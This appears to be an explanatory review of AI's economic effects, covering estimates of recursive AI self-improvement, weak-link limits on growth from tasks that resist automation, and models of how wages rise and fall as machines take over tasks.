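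They follow a small improvement around the loop. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and compute used to improve it. From this they infer that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1 percent. That adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 percent, which works out to about 15 percent per full point.

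Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain from AI on engineering tasks. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Compounded over the 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, a little over half the threshold for the loop. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. The group judges that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening.

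The estimates behind this verdict could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is self-reported by staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the top of that range would cut the gain per point to about 4 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. With the other inputs unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the fourfold gain would exceed it. The calculation also averages over more than a year, during which AI tools improved a great deal, so the latest gains per point could be larger than 9 percent. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out an extended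 and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The speed of AI progress would not be enough to tell whether a developer had passed 1. The number could exceed 1 before any acceleration became visible, and progress could be rapid without the number exceeding 1, for instance because spending on chips was rising.

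### What developers report, and what AI adds to research

Developers report steep increases in AI's contribution to their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff pasting short snippets from chatbots into their editors between 2023 and 2025, and coding agents then writing and editing whole files. According to company figures cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made better choices half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

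OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows median AI spending per researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 per researcher, which is comparable to the cost of employing one.

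These figures measure how much AI is used, not whether it speeds up discovery. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, and a company may spend heavily on agents in the hope of later gains. The spending figures are still some evidence of a benefit, because a firm that pays $600 a day presumably expects something back.

METR's own test of AI agents on a research problem gave more modest results. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors have made 82 improvements, cutting the training time 33-fold. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training another 1 percent faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

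*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent doing R&D to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the fruit on the low branches, but the rest is as hard to reach as before. If that is right, each new model that can solve slightly harder research problems brings a burst of progress, but there is no lasting acceleration until models can solve most of them.

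Scarce compute could also block the loop. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think, and about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If experiments can't be run with less compute, a million extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra research labour can replace extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like developers to run trials that give teams different amounts of labour and compute, or at least to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

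Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the economy might benefit little. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can practise such work rapidly. Much of the work businesses need is harder to check. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields.

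## Why tasks that resist automation could slow growth

If AI becomes superb at programming and mathematics but improves slowly at everything else, the slow tasks will limit total output as long as the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. In the same way, a bicycle maker whose wheels are almost free is still limited by its supply of frames. Economists call these slow tasks weak links.

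Jones's standard example, retold in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart soon after launch in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its boosters, although almost everything else on board worked.

### The arithmetic of a weak link

Suppose total output today is 1, and tasks worth a share s of it are about to become cheap and plentiful. Let X be the amount of those tasks that the economy performs and Z the amount of all other tasks, both measured so that today's amount is 1. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output Y follows this rule:

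1 / Y = s / X + (1 − s) / Z

If X and Z both double, output doubles. If only X grows, s / X shrinks towards zero and output climbs towards a ceiling:

Y = 1 / (1 − s)

If s is 50 percent, doing ten times as much of the cheap tasks raises output by 82 percent, a hundred times as much raises it by 98 percent, and an unlimited amount raises it by 100 percent. Further improvement in the same tasks therefore soon adds almost nothing.

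Jones and Tonetti give the ceiling for any elasticity σ below 1:

Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes if AI makes some tasks unlimited and nothing else changes.

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
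| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 or below, perfect automation of programming would raise output by at most about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker can do at a computer, at about a third of output. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited supply of cognitive work would raise output by just under a fifth.

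Holding everything else fixed is too strict an assumption, because people who lose cognitive work can take other jobs. Suppose half the workforce moves into the remaining human tasks and does them as well as the people already there. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain rises from 19 percent to about 48 percent. This is optimistic, since few accountants would make good electricians straight away.

The elasticity matters at least as much. It helps explain the fast growth that Potlogea and Ho reported from GATE with only 30 percent of tasks automated. At GATE's elasticity of about 0.6, an unlimited supply of tasks worth 30 percent of output raises total output by about 70 percent, or nearly 20 percent a year over three years. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is 17 percent, or about 5 percent a year. In both cases, the burst of growth ends unless AI takes over more tasks.

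The formula also supports Erdil and Besiroglu's point about slow automation. At an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles each time the share of the economy left to people halves. Automating the first half of the economy doubles output, the next quarter doubles it again, and so does the next eighth. Weak links can therefore delay fast growth for a long time and then be followed by a very large acceleration. They cap output permanently only if some essential tasks are never automated.

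### Why a cheap task earns a shrinking share

In the example with s = 50 percent, the automated tasks account for half of all income at the start. When their output has grown tenfold, their price has fallen by about 97 percent and they account for 9 percent of income. When it has grown a hundredfold, they account for 1 percent. Buyers use more of the cheaper output, but they spend most of the savings on what is still scarce, as they have done with computing since the late 1990s.

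A growing share of income goes to tasks that improve slowly, such as nursing and teaching, whose prices rise relative to everything else. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As these tasks take up more of the economy, their slow improvement pulls down overall growth.

### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to ask how much of past growth came from automation. They study productivity growth, the growth in output that does not come from adding workers or machines. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023.

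To do this they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They found no existing measure, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did each year.

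Output per worker can rise because people get better at their tasks, or because machines take over some tasks and leave more people to work on each of the others. At an elasticity of 0.3, the second effect alone would have raised labour's productivity by about 2.4 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti measure a rise of 2.3 percent, so human improvement and all other sources of progress combined would have contributed about −0.1 percent a year.

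Nearly all the growth must then have come from better machines. Machines accounted for 35 percent of income, so they had to improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to supply about 1.2 points of growth. This gap is at least 3.2 points in each of the five industries that Jones and Tonetti examine separately, and 9.5 points in computers.

Better machines could raise productivity so much only because firms kept finding new tasks for them. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines improved as they did, productivity growth in private business would have been at least 87 percent lower. The machines would have kept getting better at a fixed set of tasks that accounted for an ever smaller share of income.

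The weakest part of this account is the chatbot's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks. When Jones and Tonetti halve that rate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The choice of elasticity matters less. The gap is at least 2.2 points with an elasticity of 0.1 and at least 6.2 points with an elasticity of 0.5.

### Two speeds for the future

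Jones and Tonetti then use a version of the model to simulate future growth at two speeds of machine improvement. In the model, output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In the slower case, machines keep the 3.6-point lead over people that they have had in private business. In the faster case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The figures below come from the draft of 29 March 2026.

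| | Slower speed (private business) | Faster speed (computer industry) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Yearly growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after 75 years or more | Income becomes infinite, on paper, before 2060 |
| If people always keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

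At the slower speed, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The paths with full automation and with some tasks left to people are indistinguishable for about 75 years. At the faster speed, the growth explosion still takes some 40 years, because the economy has to remove its weak links first.

The slower path is closer to explosive growth than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number for the strength of the feedback between ideas and output, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. It is 0.95 on the slower path and 2.06 on the faster one. In their approximate formula, the slower path would pass 1 if machines took over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent. If the number were only just above 1, the explosion would still take a very long time to become noticeable.

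Their numbers are preliminary and vary between accounts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026), written earlier that March, cites output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable after 2100. The blog Bayesian Investor, discussing a talk by Jones, gives 13 percent growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario and an elasticity of 0.2. In the March draft, growth stays below 10 percent until about 2040 even on the fast path.

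### Early evidence from software

AI has changed programming more than most other work, so software firms offer an early test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. A release also takes design, testing, review and decisions about what customers want, and writing code faster does little to speed those up.

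The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate, from these two figures, of how much unlimited coding would increase releases. At an elasticity of 0.5, 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases if coding accounts for about 36 percent of a release's value. Unlimited coding would then raise releases by about 56 percent. This calculation treats the largest coding figure as typical, which exaggerates the gap between the increases in coding and releases. It also describes firms that have had little time to reorganise around the new tools, and their other tasks may speed up once they do.

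### Teams, and AI that can coordinate

Weak links also exist inside firms, which have always dealt with them by hiring people with different strengths. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask when AI could do the same. They distinguish competence (how well a worker does tasks) from coordination (how well it works with others).

In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The two skills combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so either specialist alone has a competence of only 1.8. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. Each person in a mixed firm of six produces 13.8 units, compared with 5.0 in a firm of six coders. An AI that scored 2 in both skills would be more competent than the average person working alone, who has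 a competence of 1.69, but far less competent than the team.

Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a related Google DeepMind test of 100 people in six fields. Skill in one field was only weakly related to skill in the others, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. Copies of an AI model tend to share weaknesses, so a second copy often adds capacity without making up for what the first does badly.

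Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. A larger team can divide work more finely, but its members spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over, and pursue their own aims. In the example, output per worker peaks at this number of workers:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Here c is the firm's average coordination score. Specialists score 0.75, which gives a best firm size of six. A score of 0.95 would give 34, and 0.99 would give 174. At 1 or above, a larger firm always produces more per worker.

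Imas and colleagues conclude that greater AI competence alone need not transform an economy. It makes firms more productive, and they may shrink as one manager directs more AI agents. If AI passed the coordination threshold, however, the market could shift suddenly towards a few very large firms staffed mainly by AI. Because these firms would be new, nobody would have to fit AI into existing human teams one task at a time.

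The evidence Imas and colleagues cite suggests that AI agents were a long way from the threshold. In one set of benchmark tests, teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because of conflicting aims, lost context and faulty checking. In another, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning that had to be done step by step. Both results date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. The threshold at exactly 1 comes from a formula they call a little ad hoc, and nobody has yet measured a firm's coordination on that scale.

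### Could producers remove the human links?

The record since 1950 comes from firms that added machines to processes designed around people. Someone building a factory or a software company from scratch could design it to run without people. Bayesian Investor makes the most direct case that this would overturn the weak-link result. On this view, slow tasks limit growth today because people do them, and the elasticity would stop mattering once people did none of the weak-link tasks. Growth would still be limited by things like energy supply.

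Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some work for decades, such as looking after a patient with dementia through a bad night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blog Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The forecast depends on robots matching a typical person at general physical work by around the end of this decade. Its main support is AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which the blog assumes will carry over to physical work.

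Bayesian Investor also concedes that some work, such as dementia care and sport, might resist automation, but argues that industry could expand without it. That is plausible for mines, power stations and chip factories. But growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national output, depends on what people spend their money on. If factory goods became almost free, most spending would go to care, teaching and other work people still did, and GDP growth could slow even while the number of factories kept doubling. Whether growth counted as explosive would then depend on whether it was measured by GDP or by physical output.

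Coey criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for what it leaves out. Little in the model is specific to AI, and Coey suggests five changes.

- **Targeted research.** In the model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks. In practice firms would aim research at the bottlenecks. The shrinking-share arithmetic supports this, since the tasks that remain scarce earn most of the income and so offer the largest reward for automating them.
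- **A separate loop for AI.** The model has one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves its own software faster than other technology improves.
- **Newer evidence.** Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model on more than 40 years of data, which give little weight to the last three to five years. AI may have changed how quickly research produces ideas.
- **Digital workers.** AI labour could be a third input that grows with investment in AI, which would ease the shortage of people. It would help only with the tasks that a digital worker can do, however, and rewiring a house still takes hands.
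- **Tools for the tasks people keep.** In the model, a machine either replaces a person at a task or does nothing for that person's work on it. An electrician who can ask an AI to trace a fault gets through more jobs, so the weak link itself improves.

The last of these changes might matter most in the pessimistic scenario, where people always keep some tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by judgement, and growth eventually falls to that rate. If AI tools raised that rate of improvement to 2 percent, growth would settle at about its present pace. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modelling them, and nobody can say how far they would move the dates until someone models them.

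### What evidence would decide it

Growth figures will take a long time to settle the question. On the faster path in Jones and Tonetti's draft, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, so if growth is still about 2 percent then, that timetable is wrong. But growth could still accelerate later, because on the slower path it barely changes for decades, whatever happens later.

The rate at which machines take over human tasks would be more informative, because it accounts for most of the difference between the two speeds. That rate is about 1.7 percent a year in private business and about 4 percent in the computer industry. People who know each industry could check the chatbot's estimates, and economists could repeat the measurement every few years. A rise towards 4 percent across the economy would support the optimists' view well before GDP did.

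The share of income going to computing is another early sign. If that share keeps rising while computing gets cheaper, either AI is replacing other inputs more easily than computers did, or it is spreading to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the drag from tasks that resist automation. A rise over one or two years would be weak evidence, because the share also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

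Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Their spending shows that they expect large gains, but they could be wrong. Higher profits could also come at the expense of rival firms or workers, with little extra growth in the economy as a whole.

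The most direct test is whether organisations made up largely of AI can do complete jobs. Researchers could compare teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on work that takes weeks to see whether output per agent rises or falls with team size. In software, they could track whether growth in releases starts to catch up with growth in code. The equivalent for physical work would be a factory that builds and repairs its own machines with nobody on site, at a cost competitive with that of factories that employ people.

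## Wages while automation is under way

Tasks that only people can do hold back growth, but they also keep human work valuable because buyers spend more on whatever stays scarce. When a task is automated, though, the people who did it compete for the remaining tasks. Which effect is stronger, and so whether wages rise or fall, depends largely on how much capital firms have built to do the automated work.

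### A wage that rises and then falls

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Machines do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. There are k units of capital per worker, and one unit gets as much done on an automated task as one person would. The wage is then:

wage = (k(1 − b) / b)^b

Each machine task gets k / b units of work, and each human task gets 1 / (1 − b). The fraction in the formula is the first amount divided by the second, so it measures how scarce human work is compared with machine work.

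| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker, k = 9 | Wage, k = 9 | Wage, k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| 70% | 8.6 | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 8.7 |

With nine units of capital per worker, output rises throughout the table as machines take over more tasks. The wage peaks at about 3 when machines do roughly half the tasks, then falls back to its starting level of 1 when they do 90 percent. At that point every task gets the same amount of work, whether from machines or people, so one more person adds no more to output than one more machine. Automating more tasks then has no effect unless the capital stock grows. With 99 units of capital per worker, the wage does not fall back to 1 until machines do 99 percent of the tasks.

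Capital accumulation can therefore undo the damage to wages if it keeps pace with automation. To hold the wage at 3 while automation rises from 50 to 70 percent of tasks, capital per worker must rise from 9 to about 11. It must reach about 30 at 90 percent automation and about 300 at 99 percent. Once machines do most tasks, capital has to grow about as fast as the human share of tasks shrinks.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

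Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh built a full model of this race in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, work consists of very small tasks. Teaching an economics class, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing that a student looks confused. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet takes almost none, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. At any moment machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, as computing power has.

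Tasks in this model are harder to substitute for each other than in the worked example, which makes the eventual fall in wages steeper. In one illustration, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages keep rising until machines do just over 80 percent of tasks. They then drop by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent.

Long-run wages depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, perhaps because the brain has limited computing power, machines will be able to do every task by some definite date. From then on, a person earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn, however much households save. Wages can fall to that level earlier if automation proceeds faster than capital accumulates.

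If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people, and two rates decide the outcome. One is a, the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The other is G, the rate at which capital can grow in the long run. Writing σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, Korinek and Suh prove that:

- if a is at most (1 − σ)G, wages grow for ever at a / (1 − σ);
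- if a is between (1 − σ)G and G, wages grow for ever at (G − a) / σ;
- if a is above G, wages fall to the machine's level and stay there.

Their simulations use an elasticity of 0.5, and the other settings imply that G is 18 percent.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Above 18% | None, after a fall to the machine's level |

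Below 9 percent, capital is plentiful and has too few tasks to work on, so faster automation raises pay. Above 9 percent, capital is the scarce input and faster automation spreads it more thinly. Even where wages grow for ever, they can lag far behind output. At 12 percent automation, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The proposition as printed has the share rising to one in this range, which contradicts its own growth rates.)

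Jones and Tonetti estimate that past automation took over 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year in American private business and about 4 percent in the computer industry. Both rates would be on the safe side of this table. But that result depends on G, which depends on how much a unit of capital produces once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh set this quantity, the A in Y = A K, at 0.5. If it were 0.3, G would be 8 percent, wage growth would start to slow when automation passed 4 percent a year, and wages would eventually fall if automation passed 8 percent. So if machine workers are expensive to build, a slower rate of automation is enough to bring wages down.

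### Four simulated paths

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, starting from an economy in which machines already do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. Two of these futures include AGI, with dates taken from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who in May 2023 expected AGI within 5 to 20 years.

| Path | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% more of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
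| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, with a long tail left to people | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

Under these settings, a worker's pay starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to the machine's level of 0.5, a drop of about 64 percent. Output grows by 18 percent a year once the economy has settled. In the fourth path, labor becomes scarce again once enough capital has been built, but pay is very low for several years before then.

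These paths illustrate the theory and are not forecasts. In the aggressive path, wages collapse in 2027, counting from the paper's date of March 2024. Korinek (2023) gave each of the first three paths a probability of more than 10 percent in an earlier article for the International Monetary Fund, *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) present newer scenarios, which run only to 2030, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

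Extensions to Korinek and Suh's model change its wage predictions considerably. If a fixed factor such as minerals earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even on the business-as-usual path, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines, because the fixed factor slows the accumulation of capital. If AI also automates research, better technology raises the earnings of both machines and people, and wages can grow rapidly after they have fallen. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they do not combine them in one model, so the paper does not show which would be larger.

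Workers also differ in how complex a task they can do. When automation passes a worker's limit, that worker's pay drops to the cost of using a machine instead, and people who have invested heavily in skills lose the most. If there is always some harder task, a shrinking group earns ever higher wages while nearly everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine. Average pay could still look healthy for some time.

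A government could also deliberately slow automation. In the baseline AGI path, a planner who cares only about wage growth lets automation run until year 14 and then holds it back, so wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced. Automating and paying workers out of the proceeds would be much cheaper, if someone could make the owners of the machines agree to it.

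### Smooth and sudden transitions

In Korinek and Suh's main model, firms can move capital freely to any newly automated task. In reality, data centres can't do the work of tractors, so they also consider what happens when a batch of tasks suddenly becomes possible to automate but firms have not yet built the compute to do them. At first people keep doing most of this work, and a unit of compute earns as much as the person it replaces. As firms add compute, wages fall. Once nobody works on those tasks, further compute makes their output cheaper without displacing anyone, and wages rise again.

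Restrepo follows the same problem through a whole transition to AGI. He compares two extremes, one in which automation is always limited by compute and one in which it is always limited by knowledge of how to automate a task. For example, insurance adjusters might file claims, estimate damage and negotiate with customers, with filing taking the least compute and negotiating the most.

If compute is scarce, AI initially costs too much to use, even though it could do all three tasks. It takes over filing first, when compute becomes cheap enough. As the adjusters move into the other two tasks, their pay falls gradually with the price of compute. Once they have all left filing, their pay can rise again. AI starts to negotiate only when their wage has risen to the cost of the compute that could replace them, so their pay does not drop suddenly at the end. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

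If enough compute is already available and only algorithms limit automation, AI takes over each task as soon as developers work out how to automate it. Filing jobs disappear at once. The adjusters' pay may jump up or down, depending on whether the savings are large enough to raise demand for the rest of their work. Until AI can negotiate, adjusters may earn a large premium because the economy needs work that only they can do. Once it can, the premium disappears immediately and their pay drops to the value of the compute that replaces them. Two equally skilled people could have very different incomes for years because developers automated one person's task first.

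Korinek and Suh's collapses are closer to this second kind, since the state of technology sets the pace of automation in their main model. The two papers also seem to disagree about whether workers end up better off, and much of that disagreement comes from the starting point. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI exceed those in an economy with no compute. In the worked example, the wage in such an economy is 1, so a worker whose wage had already reached 3 would be worse off if it returned to 1. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from full automation if they start from today's partial automation.

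Thompson and colleagues also expect the real path to mix the two extremes, with compute limiting some tasks and algorithms limiting others. As evidence that compute can be the limit, they cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Better algorithms, on the other hand, improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Progress that fast could make a task that was too expensive to automate cheap to automate within a year or two. The change would feel sudden to the person doing the task, whichever limit had applied before.

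### New tasks

During past automation, people gained new tasks as machines took over old ones. Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory in which technology also creates new tasks that people at first do better than machines. New tasks raise the wage in the worked example. When machines do 70 of 100 tasks and there are nine units of capital per worker, the wage is 2.6. If 40 new tasks appear that only people can do, machines do 70 of 140 tasks, or half, and the wage returns to 3.

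New tasks for workers may not appear fast enough to offset the effect of automation on wages. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) describes three papers in which Acemoglu and Restrepo disputed the common prediction that robots would create far more jobs than they destroyed. They concluded that automation had worsened inequality and held wages down since the 1980s, and would continue to do so without intervention.

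AGI might take the new tasks as well. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job only recombines small tasks that people have always done. For example, chatbots created the job of prompt engineer, which consisted of deciding what output one wanted, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If AI can already do each of those tasks, it can do the new job from the first day. Restrepo's definition of AGI has the same implication because it covers all economically valuable work, including new work.

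The argument is convincing for AGI but weaker for the years before it. A new job helps workers as long as it includes something machines can't yet do, or can't do cheaply, and many new jobs probably will. That advantage may not last as long as it did in the past, because firms once had to design a new machine for each new task, whereas a general AI system may need only instructions. Korinek and Suh's model also assumes that no task is ever truly new, which they support with examples rather than data.

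### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

The wages discussed so far all equal what the last hour of work adds to output. Many people earn more than that because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays above the going rate to keep staff motivated. Economists call the extra pay a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024; working paper, revised October 2025) argues that firms have an extra incentive to automate these jobs.

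Suppose a machinist earns $40 an hour and could earn $30 in their next-best job. A firm that replaces the machinist with a robot that does the same work for $35 an hour saves $5, but the machinist loses $10. The country is $5 an hour poorer because it spends $35 on machinery to free up an hour of work worth $30 elsewhere. Without the $10 rent, which is the gap between the machinist's wage and their next-best wage, the firm would have kept the machinist.

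Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and place of birth, and compared their wages in 1980 and 2016. To estimate the share of its tasks each group had lost to machines, they used the industries it worked in, how much routine work it did there, and how far robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had cut labour's share of income in those industries. Allowing for gender, education and changes in the mix of industries, they found that if a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks, its average wage fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups.

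Within each group, automation went with larger wage losses for better-paid workers. Each additional 10 percentage points of tasks lost went with a fall in wages of about 16 percent for workers in the bottom 40 percent of their group, but 25 to 30 percent for those between the 70th and 90th percentiles, as one would expect if machines had removed the group's best-paid jobs and pushed people into ordinary ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo then checked whether the automated jobs had paid rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere, by looking at evidence such as how much people earned after losing a job and how rarely they quit it. Their central estimate is that these jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, and that lost rents explain a fifth of the relative fall in wages.

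Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the rise in US wage inequality between groups of workers since 1980 to automation, with 10 of those points due to lost rents (pay above what workers could earn elsewhere). They also estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, but that moving people out of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of this gain.

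The wage results are the stronger part of the paper, because several measures of rents give similar answers. They depend on the assumption that machines took over only routine tasks, and at the same rate for every group within an industry. The productivity result is weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on how much most kinds of automation saved, so they applied the 30 percent saving from industrial robots to all of them. They also assume that rents stay fixed when a machine threatens the job. If workers instead accept lower pay to keep their jobs, the wage still falls but the economy wastes less.

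The mechanism is not specific to robots, and it suggests that the models of AGI leave out a loss. Employers have the strongest reason to use AI in jobs that pay workers more than their next-best job would, even when AI is only slightly cheaper than those workers. In professions such as medicine and law, a licence can strengthen the reason to automate by raising pay, but it can also make it illegal for a machine to do the work.

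## Scenarios to 2030 and what the data show so far

In a September 2026 working paper, Korinek and colleagues quantify the race between automation and capital in the United States up to 2030. The paper was published by the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* identifies Korinek and Peter McCrory, another of the five authors, as Anthropic economists, and the team used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Anthropic's interests could bias the results in either direction, because an AI developer gains if investors think its technology is powerful but loses if voters think it will put millions out of work. The equations and settings are public, though, and anyone can change the main assumptions in an online tool.

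### From AI use to output and wages

The model works with single performances of a task, such as the review of one contract. Lawyers may use AI for some reviews and not for others. Each scenario starts from five assumptions about AI at work:

- the share of people's present tasks that AI can affect;
- how often people or firms actually use AI for those tasks;
- how much AI raises productivity when they do;
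- how much of this work AI does alone, without a worker;
- how many new tasks people gain for each task that AI takes over.

In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks in 2030 and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI takes part in 12 percent of the work that people did before. It makes that work about 57 percent more productive, or 0.45 on the model's logarithmic scale. Pay makes up 60 percent of national income, so productivity across the economy rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 percent.

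Output rises by more than that, 8.3 percent, because automated work needs machines. This raises the return on capital, so investors increase the capital stock by 14 percent, which accounts for about 5 of the 8.3 percentage points.

The supply of capital also determines who gets the gain. If investors had time to build every machine worth building, the return to capital would fall back to its usual level and wages would rise by 5.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 capital will have adjusted only part of the way, growing by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, so the average wage rises by only about 2 percent.

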